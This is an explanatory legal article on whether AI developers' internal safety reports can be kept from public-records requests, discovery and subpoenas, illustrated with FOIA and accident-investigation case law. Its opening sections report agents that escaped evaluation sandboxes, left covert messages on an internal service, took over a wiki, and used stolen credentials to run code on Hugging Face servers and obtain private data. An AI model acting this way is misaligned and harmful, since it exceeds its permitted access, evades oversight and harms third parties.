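# Confidentiality of AI staff safety reports against public-records and disclosure demands

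## What is a staff safety report, and who can demand to see it?

A staff safety report is an account, from someone who works for or with an AI developer, of a hazard, an incident or a breach of safety rules. The reporter may be an engineer, a contractor or an intern, and may report to a manager, a company hotline, an outside body or a government office. Some reports concern a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Employers and agencies often promise to keep the report, or the reporter's name, confidential because they expect people who fear exposure to keep quiet. Whether the report stays confidential when someone with legal power demands it depends largely on who holds it at the time and on the kind of demand.

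Aviation and medicine have run reporting systems of this sort for decades, but AI has much less experience with them. Wei and Heim, of the research organisations RAND and GovAI, observed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that AI incident reporting had yet to start on a wide scale. They define an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, includes whistleblower protections and adverse event reporting among its principles for governing the most capable models.

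Companies also write their own definitions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers employees, agents, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. A person can therefore raise a safety concern without accusing anyone, as usually happens after a near miss.

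### The July 2026 incident

The event that made this a live legal question began in May 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training several research models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many of the sandboxes had no internet access but connected to Artifactory, an internal service from which models could install software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on the models began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, and on May 26 one agent tricked the service into fetching pages from the open internet. The agents' traffic knocked the service out on July 4. The security team rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

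The agents escaped again, and on July 10 one of them gathered 14 exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, largely to find answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. On July 20 OpenAI traced the attack to its own evaluations, and it said so publicly the next day.

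In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's account. That information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, and this failure matters more here than the hacking does. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

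In September OpenAI announced a new process that lets any employee flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Safety and alignment teams then sort the case into one of three tracks (ready for disclosure, minor investigation, larger investigation), with publication deadlines for the simpler ones. An employee whose colleagues overrule a call for disclosure can appeal to senior leadership. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew about this but chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company explained that the episode did not amount to a security incident.

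This channel is unusual for the person reporting because its purpose is publication. An employee who uses it should expect the substance of her report to become public if the reviewers agree with her, though she might still want to keep her name confidential.

### Four places a report can sit

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI developer runs an evaluation overnight. In the morning she finds that the test model got through a misconfigured software mirror, reached a university's network, listed some files and stopped. It did not take or damage anything. She writes a two-page report on the incident, naming the colleague who had loosened a network rule the week before, and submits it on the understanding that only a small safety team will know who wrote it.

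If an employee uses the company's internal channel, the company keeps the report on its servers and decides who reads it. The channel can be as ordinary as a conversation with a manager or a message to human resources. The 2024 version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* listed both among the routes, and it also left staff free to go to any government agency.

She or her employer might instead send it to an industry or third-party exchange, a private body that collects reports so that other companies can learn from them. Outside investigators belong in the same category, since they also end up with sensitive accounts on their own machines. After the July incident, OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, and OpenAI (2026) announced that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved.

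Someone may also voluntarily give the report to a government agency. For example, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice describes its investigation and invites anyone with information about similar cybersecurity incidents to contact the attorney general's office.

An agency may also receive an account of the event because the law requires the company to file one. California requires the largest developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, a class of serious events defined in the law. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the July break-in did not qualify, because the duty covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm and excludes evaluations of the kind OpenAI was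 running. If that is right, the engineer's near miss would not qualify either. Under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, companies send reports to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities but, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, not to the public.

A two-page report that starts in the internal channel can end up in all of these places within a month, and each copy then has its own legal position.

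### Four ways to demand it

People tend to think of these demands as public-records requests. In the United States, the federal version comes from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. Under the U.S. Code, an agency must make its records available to "any person" who reasonably describes them, and must decide within 20 working days whether to comply. A requester who is refused can sue. The judge reviews the refusal afresh and may read the disputed record in private, and the agency bears the burden of justifying its decision.

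But FOIA covers only government bodies, so a journalist can't use it to demand an AI company's files. The Digital Media Law Project's *What Records Are Available Under FOIA* explains that the act does not cover private organisations, but that records they file with a federal agency may be open to request. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA): An Introduction* defines an agency record as one that the agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request comes in. The engineer's report can therefore be requested only if an agency has a copy, and only from that agency. If an official merely read the report on a screen at the company's office without taking a copy, there would probably be no copy to request, though the official's own notes might be open to request.

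Who can demand a report also depends on which part of government holds it. Barczewski (2024) explains in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA): A Legal Overview* that the act excludes Congress and the federal courts, and that courts have also excluded the National Security Council and other White House units that only advise the President. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Anybody could request those reports under FOIA if they went to an executive department, but not if they went to the staff of the National Security Council. The federal act doesn't cover state agencies either, but every state has its own public-records law, so California's rules would apply to a request to its Office of Emergency Services.

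Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to hand over relevant documents. It applies to private companies as easily as to public bodies. Hugging Face could use it if it sued OpenAI. The State of California can use it because it sued OpenAI in November 2026, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported.

A subpoena or legislative demand doesn't require a pending lawsuit. An attorney general can order a company to produce documents while still deciding whether to sue, and a committee of Congress can do so for its own inquiries. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects ranging from advertising to company policies, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. In August, fifteen attorneys general told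 the company to preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. California issued its own subpoena at the start of October. A preservation demand doesn't require a company to hand anything over, but a company that deleted its staff's reports after receiving one would be in serious trouble.

The remaining demand is a duty to report or publish, which applies without anyone asking. A statute names an event, and anyone the statute covers must tell an authority or the public when that event occurs. The duty normally applies to the event, not to any particular document, so the company can keep the engineer's two pages private and describe the same event in its official filing. Federal agencies must also post a record online once they have released it and people have asked for it three times.

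The grid below shows only whether someone can demand a report held in a given place. Even where the entry is "yes", the holder may have good grounds for refusing.

| Where the report sits | Public-records request | Discovery | Subpoena or legislative demand | Duty to report or publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's internal channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the event described |
| Private exchange or outside investigator | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely; the duty usually falls on the developer |
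| Agency that received it voluntarily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, for the agency |
| Agency that received it under a legal duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, for the agency |

The two agency rows match because who can ask for a report does not depend on how the agency received it. How the agency received it can affect whether the agency releases it, since some grounds for refusal apply to material that a company had to submit and others to material that somebody volunteered.

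### Exemption, privilege and assurance

People use "confidential" for three different kinds of protection. One is an exemption, a rule that allows or requires a government body to withhold a record from a public-records request. FOIA has nine, and Barczewski stresses that they allow agencies to withhold records but don't require it. An agency with a valid exemption can therefore still release the report unless another statute forbids it. An exemption also does not by itself block a court order or a subpoena, and under FOIA the exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch interprets this as a right of each chamber and its committees, and generally treats a request from an individual member like one from the public, though at least one federal appeals court has disagreed.

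A privilege keeps material out of discovery or evidence. If the company's lawyers interview the engineer to advise the company, attorney–client privilege will usually protect their notes of the interview. But it will not protect the fact that the model reached the university's network, so the other side's lawyers can question her about that under oath. The privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it without her consent.

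An assurance of confidentiality is a promise that an employer, an agency or an intermediary makes to the person who files the report. It can bind whoever made it, but journalists, litigants and attorneys general made no such promise, so it protects the report from them only if an exemption or privilege gives it force.

Each of these may cover the reporter's identity, the contents of the report, or both, and the two are often treated differently. FOIA's exemption for records compiled for law enforcement specifically covers the identity of a confidential source. To protect personal privacy, agencies may also delete identifying details from records they publish. In both cases the rest of the document can still be released. Wei and Heim likewise treat reporters' anonymity as a separate design choice from who receives the reports.

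Many people who file safety reports care most about keeping their names confidential. The engineer may not mind if the whole industry learns about the misconfigured mirror, so long as her manager and the colleague she named never find out who reported it. The standard remedy is de-identification, the removal of names and telling details, and it works well when a report could have come from any of several thousand pilots or nurses. But her evaluation ran on one night and only three people had access to the logs, so the two pages would still point to her with her name blacked out.

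## Can an agency's promise alone keep a report from a public-records request?

No, a federal agency must release a report it promised to keep secret unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions covers it, and a promise is not itself an exemption. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court whose FOIA rulings carry the most weight because any requester may sue in Washington, observed in *Ackerly v. Ley* (1969) that a pledge of confidentiality cannot by itself override the act. But a promise can help justify withholding a report under several exemptions that depend partly on whether the person who supplied the information expected secrecy.

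Suppose the engineer emails her two-page report to a federal official, who writes back that the agency will keep it confidential. A year later, a journalist asks the agency for every report it has received about AI models leaving their test environments. To withhold the engineer's report, the agency has to find an exemption that covers it.

### Records that another statute protects

Exemption 3 applies where another statute keeps the record from the public. In the dispute that led to the Supreme Court's *Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration v. Robertson* (1975), it came close to letting an agency's promise keep records private. In the summer of 1970, researchers associated with the Center for the Study of Responsive Law asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its analyses of how commercial airlines operated and maintained their aircraft. The airlines' trade association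 objected, and the FAA refused. The agency explained that its inspectors relied on airlines to open their records and procedures, and that its assurance that the findings would stay private was a major incentive for an airline "to hide nothing". At oral argument, counsel read aloud an affidavit that described this as an understanding between the airlines and the FAA.

Besides the understanding, the FAA had a 1958 statute that let anyone object to the release of information in a report. The agency then had to withhold the information if, in its judgment, release would hurt the objector and the public interest did not require it. The lower courts thought this discretion too broad for the statute to count as an exemption under FOIA, but seven justices disagreed. Chief Justice Burger noted that Congress had known of nearly 100 secrecy statutes when it passed FOIA and had chosen to leave them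 in force. He wrote that Congress could reasonably have decided that guaranteed confidentiality would bring in the most safety information, and that it was not the courts' role to review that choice.

Congress disliked the result and amended Exemption 3 in 1976. A statute now qualifies only if it leaves the agency no discretion about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of material. A 2009 amendment also requires newer statutes to cite Exemption 3 expressly. A general power to withhold whatever the public interest does not require the agency to disclose, like the one that qualified in *Robertson*, would no longer be enough.

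The remaining protection is strong, but it covers only specific kinds of information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* lists separate statutory provisions for cockpit voice recordings, passenger lists and safety information that companies volunteer. An official who receives the engineer's email cannot create such a provision by promising confidentiality.

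### Business information and the nuclear operators' reports

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". AI companies would probably invoke it most often. The decision that best fits their situation concerned nuclear power, where operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private exchange for safety reports. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, INPO analysed events at nuclear plants, picked out the significant ones and circulated those with lessons for other plants.

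INPO also voluntarily gave reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to Cowen, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, it did so on condition that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under FOIA. The NRC refused, and the parties litigated for the next eight years.

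They were fighting over a test that the D.C. Circuit had set in 1974 in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. Under it, information was confidential only if its release would probably impair the government's ability to get such information in the future, or would cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. The Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts that the trial court found impairment in 1986, but a divided appeals panel sent the case back in 1987 for evidence of exactly how the quality of the reports would suffer. INPO joined the case, the trial court ruled for the NRC again, and a second panel was still unsatisfied. Because the NRC could have compelled the information anyway, it had to prove that release would make the reports less frank, which nobody could observe unless the NRC released them.

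The full court then took the case and in August 1992 ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It limited the *National Parks* test to information that a business is required to supply. Information that a business volunteers would be categorically exempt if the business would not customarily release it to the public. The majority reasoned that the government needs voluntary submissions to keep coming, whereas it will receive compulsory ones regardless and is concerned with whether they stay reliable.

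One objection is that an agency with the power to demand reports could request them as voluntary submissions instead, and so keep them from the public. The majority answered that FOIA does not require agencies to use their regulatory powers in whatever way would make the most information public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, led the four dissenters, who would have kept the older test. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

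An AI developer that volunteered near-miss reports to a federal office in the 1990s would have been in much the same position as INPO. The NRC won because INPO did not customarily release its reports to the public. INPO's condition that the NRC keep them confidential was good evidence of that practice, but the ruling did not require the NRC to have agreed to it.

### What the Supreme Court left open in 2019

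*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* replaced the *National Parks* test. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in through food stamps. The retailers kept these figures private, and the government had long promised them that it would do the same. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court consulted 1960s dictionaries, which defined "confidential" as private or secret, and found nothing in those definitions that required substantial competitive harm.

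The dictionaries suggested two conditions for information to be confidential. The owner customarily keeps it private, which the Court held is always required, and the recipient gives some assurance of secrecy. The grocers met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether private information loses its protection when a business hands it over without any assurance. It held that information is confidential "at least" when both conditions are met.

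Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would also have required that release cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He argued that embarrassment should not be enough, and that FOIA does little to help people examine dealings between business and government if the two can agree to keep them secret. For safety reports, this is the main objection to the majority's rule, because an account of a company ignoring a warning may harm only its reputation.

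The Justice Department has since told agencies how to handle the open question in its *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*. An official first asks whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. If so, and the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality, the information is confidential. If the government gave no assurance, the official asks whether it indicated that it would publish the information. If not, the information is still confidential. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* interprets this to mean that a business does not currently need an assurance when it submits information. Courts are free to disagree with the guidance, and the Supreme Court may eventually do so.

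An agency's promise therefore matters less than most people would expect. Evaluation results that a developer keeps to itself will probably meet the definition of "confidential" even without a promise, but incident details it has already published on its blog will not meet it, whatever an official promised. The same definition now applies whether a company volunteered the information or had to file it. However, compulsory filings more often come with published rules on what the agency will disclose, and these rules count as notice to the company.

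In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the FAA withhold documents that Boeing had submitted to get the 737 MAX recertified after two fatal crashes. Flyers Rights, an airline passengers' group, had sued for the documents. The court allowed the FAA to withhold them under FOIA's Exemption 4, even though FAA officials had publicly committed to transparency about the recertification. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, uses the Boeing documents as an example when it argues that business submissions can educate the public about serious safety risks and about how well regulators do their jobs.

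### Is an engineer's warning "commercial"?

Information has to be commercial as well as confidential, and it is harder to argue that the engineer's report is commercial. In the leading case, a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked the Federal Bureau of Prisons for its records on buying pentobarbital, the drug it used to execute 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021 (D.C. Circuit, 2023). The Bureau withheld the contractors' names. Nobody disputed that the contractors and the government had kept the names confidential.

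The court still rejected the Bureau's argument. According to the Justice Department's digest of the decision, *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ* (2023), the judges refused to extend Exemption 4 to anything that someone tells the government in confidence. The Bureau argued that exposure would drive suppliers out of the market, but information does not become commercial just because releasing it would have commercial consequences. Two months earlier, a trial judge in a similar case, summarised in the Justice Department's *ACLU v. BOP* (2022), had accepted suppliers' requests for secrecy and the government's agreement as grounds for finding "confidential commercial information". After the appeal ruling, such an agreement can prove only that information is confidential, not that it is commercial.

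The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025) also depended on the meaning of "commercial." Journalists had asked for reports in which federal contractors describe the composition of their workforces, and the court held that these reports were not commercial.

Older cases favour the companies. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit treated safety data from clinical trials as commercial because manufacturers needed it to win approval for their products. In 1987, at an earlier stage of *Critical Mass*, it treated INPO's reports as commercial because news of safety problems could affect the fortunes of its member utilities. The 1987 reasoning depends on the consequences of release, so it has been harder to rely on since the pentobarbital decision.

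Nobody has yet litigated the question for an AI incident report, but a court would probably treat parts of the engineer's two pages differently. It would likely call the software mirror's configuration and the unreleased model's capabilities commercial, because both concern the product the company sells or how it builds that product. Her statement that a colleague broke policy by loosening a network rule is harder to classify as commercial, and her opinion that managers are rushing the tests is harder still. A court following the Ninth Circuit could well order the release of that opinion.

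In *Critical Mass* and *Argus Leader*, the businesses supplied their own information and wanted it kept private. The engineer, by contrast, may be giving the agency information that her employer would never have sent. Exemption 4 may still apply, because she is a "person" under the exemption and the employer does keep the information private. But it would protect the employer's secrets, and it would not help her if the agency decided to publish the technical details.

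### Her name

Two exemptions protect personal privacy. Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy. Exemption 7(C) covers records compiled for law enforcement, and the agency's burden is lighter because it need only show that release could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Under both, the court weighs the individual's privacy against the public interest. Since *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the only public interest that counts is learning how the government does its work. A company cannot use either exemption for itself, since the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that corporations have no personal privacy under 7(C).

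In *Department of State v. Ray* (1991), the Supreme Court considered how a promise of confidentiality affects this balance. The United States had sent some Haitians home, and American officials had interviewed them under such a promise to find out whether their government was mistreating them. A lawyer for Haitian asylum seekers wanted the names so that he could check the official account. The Court let the State Department withhold them. It said that a promise of confidentiality does not necessarily prohibit disclosure, but that the lower court had given this one too little weight, because people who are promised confidentiality may discuss things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

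That helps the engineer considerably. Her name reveals little about how an agency operates, and exposure could end her career. She would have a strong case for withholding her name even without a promise, and a promise strengthens it. Protection is less certain for a senior executive who reports a hazard in an official capacity, or where the public has a real need to find out whether the agency ignored a warning from someone in a position to know.

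For records compiled for law enforcement, Exemption 7(D) goes further and requires no balancing. It protects the identity of a confidential source. It also protects the information the source supplied if a criminal law enforcement authority compiled the record during a criminal investigation, or an agency did so in a lawful national security intelligence investigation. This protection depends largely on a promise of confidentiality, so courts have looked closely at whether anyone made one.

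The leading case is *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993). Vincent Landano, who had been convicted in New Jersey of murdering a police officer during a robbery, believed that prosecutors had hidden evidence and asked the FBI for its files on the killing. The FBI argued that courts should presume that everyone who speaks to it in a criminal investigation is a confidential source. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption because it would also cover people who don't care who knows they talked to the FBI. The Court allowed the government to infer confidentiality from narrower circumstances, such as a paid informant's relationship with the FBI or the danger to a witness of a gang murder. It also held that a source need not expect total secrecy, only that the FBI will share the information no further than law enforcement requires.

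An agency that relies on an express promise of confidentiality has to prove it made one. In *Campbell v. Department of Justice* (1998), the D.C. Circuit asked for evidence such as a note on the document, a statement from an official with personal knowledge, or a written policy in force at the time. An engineer who speaks to the FBI about a model that broke into a university's network should therefore ask for the assurance in writing and check that the agent records it. If the engineer instead spoke to a research office with no enforcement role, the office's notes would probably fall outside Exemption 7(D), however firm the promise, because the office would not have compiled them for law enforcement.

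Another exemption, Exemption 5, protects certain internal government documents. In a case about statements to air-crash investigators, the Supreme Court remarked that the government would not have obtained the statements without its assurance of confidentiality, a point the Justice Department has made to agencies.

### Partial release and the test of harm

An exemption for part of a record does not protect the rest. FOIA requires an agency to remove the exempt material and release any portion that can reasonably be separated from it, and courts excuse the agency only when the two are too entangled to separate. For the engineer, this usually means that the agency deletes her name, the colleague's name and the network settings, and releases what is left. But the date and the name of the university could still identify her. The agency can delete such details under the privacy exemptions if it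 knows that they identify someone. She should tell the agency this when she files, because an official reading the report a year later may not know.

Even when an exemption applies, the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release. This test does not apply to records under Exemption 3. For other records, an agency that says only that disclosure might discourage people from reporting risks falling short. In *Reporters Committee v. FBI* (2021), a case about internal deliberations, the D.C. Circuit required a focused and concrete account of the harm.

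Courts disagree about how the 2016 test applies to business information. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider the test in *Argus Leader* because that case arose from a 2011 request. Some trial judges have since held that the loss of confidentiality is itself the harm, in which case the test adds almost nothing. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that the agency must foresee harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. This reading restores, through a different statute, the harm requirement that Justice Breyer argued for unsuccessfully in *Argus Leader*. In courts that agree, a company that wanted to withhold a safety report that was merely embarrassing would have to explain how publication would harm its business.

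### California and New York

Courts in the two states with frontier AI laws have each dealt with a bare promise.

A waste-disposal company gave the city of West Covina, California, financial data to support a rate increase, and the city assured the company that the data would stay private. After the city approved the increase, a local newspaper asked to see the data. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Court of Appeal ordered the city to release the data, holding that the city's assurances could not turn a public record into a private one.

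To withhold a report, a California agency must find a specific exemption or use the general one, which requires the public interest in withholding to clearly outweigh the public interest in disclosure. A promise of confidentiality can count as evidence that an exemption applies. For example, the state's privilege for official information protects what a public employee acquired in confidence, but only if the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure. An engineer who complains to the Attorney General has a better argument that doesn't depend on a promise, because the public-records act separately exempts complaints to that office and its investigations. The act treats the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, the same way. Legislators can also exempt a particular kind of filing, as California did in its frontier AI law.

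In *Washington Post Co. v. New York State Insurance Department* (1984), the newspaper requested insurance companies' meeting minutes that were in the department's possession. The department had long promised the companies confidentiality. New York's highest court held that these promises did not affect whether the minutes were public records, because the law covers whatever an agency holds, whoever wrote it. Confidentiality matters only when the agency tries to show that an exemption applies.

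New York's exemption for business records is narrower than the federal one. An agency must show that disclosure would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company, which is close to the test the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*. The same near-miss report could therefore be exempt under federal law but open to the public under New York's. The state's privacy exemption lists information reported in confidence as an example, but only where the information is personal and not relevant to the agency's ordinary work. An AI safety report to an office that oversees AI safety would be unlikely to qualify.

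### How driverless-car reports have fared

Companies that test automated vehicles are the closest working precedent for AI developers, because they have been filing incident reports with American regulators for years. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. The agency publishes the data, but the reporting form lets a company claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

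Anyone trying to work out why a crash happened would need these fields. Tesla has routinely claimed confidentiality for its narratives, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has left most of its own readable. The *Washington Post* sued the agency for Tesla's withheld information. In June 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep it secret, arguing that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its software performed. The legal duty to report has therefore made the existence of each crash public, but the company still largely decides whether the explanation is public too.

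Someone asked the California Department of Motor Vehicles for Waymo's application for a permit to run driverless cars, including its account of how it handles emergencies and analyses collisions. The department let Waymo black out what it considered trade secrets. When the requester challenged the deletions, the department did not defend them and told Waymo that it would release the material unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued in January 2022, and the following month a judge in Sacramento sided with the company. The ruling binds no other court. An AI developer might conclude that the agency accepted secrecy only until somebody objected, after which the company had to pay its own lawyers to keep the material private. An individual engineer would probably not have the money to sue or be warned before the release.

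### Requests to federal AI offices

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the obvious federal agency to hold AI test results, since it evaluates models and works with the leading developers. It has published some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that NIST lists for April 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. But in June the White House ordered it to stop publishing model evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Unless the centre publishes its results voluntarily, outsiders will have to request them.

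No published court decision appears to have dealt with a request for the centre's test results or for incident reports it holds. The requests that have become public sought other things. In March 2025, for example, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and members of its industry consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". If someone requested a developer's test results, NIST would probably rely on Exemption 4, and under *Argus Leader* it would have a good case for withholding anything the developer had kept private. NIST would find it much harder to withhold an engineer's letter to the centre about her employer's safety culture, apart from her name.

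The most closely related lawsuit concerns the federal framework for reviewing AI models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most capable models. The White House announced in August that it had completed the framework but would not publish it. According to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an official reportedly explained that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It sued on September 1, saying that none of them had produced any documents.

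The group wants the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the terms of their participation. It has not asked for classified benchmarks or test results. But the terms could strongly affect later requests for results, because they may include the government's assurances to developers about secrecy or a warning that it might publish what it learns. Under the Justice Department's guidance, either could determine whether a developer's submissions count as confidential.

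## How have courts treated what witnesses tell accident investigators?

American courts have let the armed forces withhold what witnesses told air-crash investigators in confidence, both in lawsuits over a crash and in response to FOIA requests. Courts first upheld these promises of confidentiality when no statute backed them, so an assurance alone can sometimes be enough. But judges developed the rule for military aircraft and have not settled whether it covers a private company's engineer who talks to a civilian agency.

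### The B-25 crash

On May 17, 1956, a B-25 bomber took off from Lowry Air Force Base in Denver. One of its pilots soon reported a propeller spinning too fast, and the plane crashed before it could return. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued United Aircraft, which had made the propeller assemblies, and sought the Air Force's accident report. Officials let him look at the report briefly, but not copy it or take notes. When he subpoenaed the Secretary of the Air Force, the Secretary replied that the report was privileged.

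The Air Force's Inspector General explained that his investigators could not compel anyone to testify, so they promised witnesses to use what they heard only for flight safety and not to reveal it outside the Air Force. He added that manufacturers' technical staff, who helped with the investigations, could hardly be expected to find their own company at fault if their reports could be used against it.

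The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). It held that a report is privileged if investigators obtained it largely through promises of confidentiality and its release would hamper an important government program. The Secretary's position was stronger because the government was not a party to the lawsuit and because he had agreed to let Machin question the witnesses under oath. He had also agreed to let the witnesses refresh their memories from their earlier statements to investigators, but Machin could not read those statements himself.

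The privilege covered the testimony of private parties, any conclusions that drew on it, and the Air Force's own deliberations and recommendations. It did not cover the factual findings of the Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage. The Secretary offered Machin the mechanics' reports with the opinions cut out, but the court ruled that this was not enough. If a mechanic thought the propeller was defective, Machin was entitled to read that too, and a judge would decide what to remove.

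The court asked whether the person would have spoken as freely without the promise of confidentiality, rather than simply separating fact from opinion. A mechanic inspecting a broken propeller would probably write the same report even if a lawyer were going to read it, but a crew member describing his own mistake might not. For the engineer whose test model reached a university's network, the log extracts in her report are like the mechanic's findings. Her account of who loosened the network rule is closer to the crew member's statement, especially if she loosened it herself.

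### Two investigations of the same accident

The Supreme Court dealt with the privilege two decades later, in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). The engine of an Air Force F-106B had failed in flight in October 1973, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was severely injured when he ejected. Air Force regulations required two separate investigations.

The "collateral" investigation collected evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and every other purpose except safety. Its witnesses testified under oath, and its record was public. The safety investigation existed only to prevent another accident. Its witnesses did not take an oath, and investigators promised to use their statements only for that purpose.

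The U.S. Department of Justice's brief, *United States of America v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1983), describes how the Air Force kept its safety and collateral investigations separate. The safety board gave the collateral board its factual material and the names of its witnesses, but not their confidential statements. The collateral board, made up of different officers, then interviewed the same people again. A witness could not avoid public questions by talking to the safety board first, but a disciplinary panel would not see what he had told the safety board. But the U.S. Supreme Court quotes a regulation that let an airman facing a court-martial get a court order for any statement, sworn or not, by a witness who testified against him.

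Hoover sued the companies that designed and made his ejection equipment. Two of them, Weber Aircraft and Mills Manufacturing, wanted the statements that Hoover and the airman who rigged his parachute gave to the safety board. The Air Force handed over the whole collateral record and parts of the safety report, but not the statements. Because *Machin* was an obstacle to discovery, the companies filed FOIA requests for the same documents.

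The Air Force relied on Exemption 5, which covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters." An agency must show that the document is internal to government and that a privilege would normally keep it out of discovery in litigation with a private party. The Ninth Circuit ordered the release of the factual parts of the statements because Congress had not mentioned the *Machin* privilege when it wrote the exemption.

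All nine justices disagreed. Justice Stevens wrote that the exemption covers privileges that normally block discovery, because otherwise a litigant who lost a discovery dispute could get the same papers through a FOIA request. He added that courts had recognised this privilege for some twenty years. The companies said it was unfair to make them defend Hoover's lawsuit without the statements. The Court answered that their need made no difference under FOIA, but that they could take the argument to the judge in the lawsuit, who might order disclosure if they showed a particular need.

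The Court left two questions open in its footnotes. Weber Aircraft had argued that a civilian's statement to the Air Force could not be an internal document, but the Court did not decide this because both witnesses were Air Force personnel. It also assumed, without deciding, that the *Machin* privilege was valid, because the companies had not challenged it properly. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1984), Justice O'Connor asked the companies' lawyer why they had not, and he said it was a tactical decision.

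### Would the witnesses really have gone quiet?

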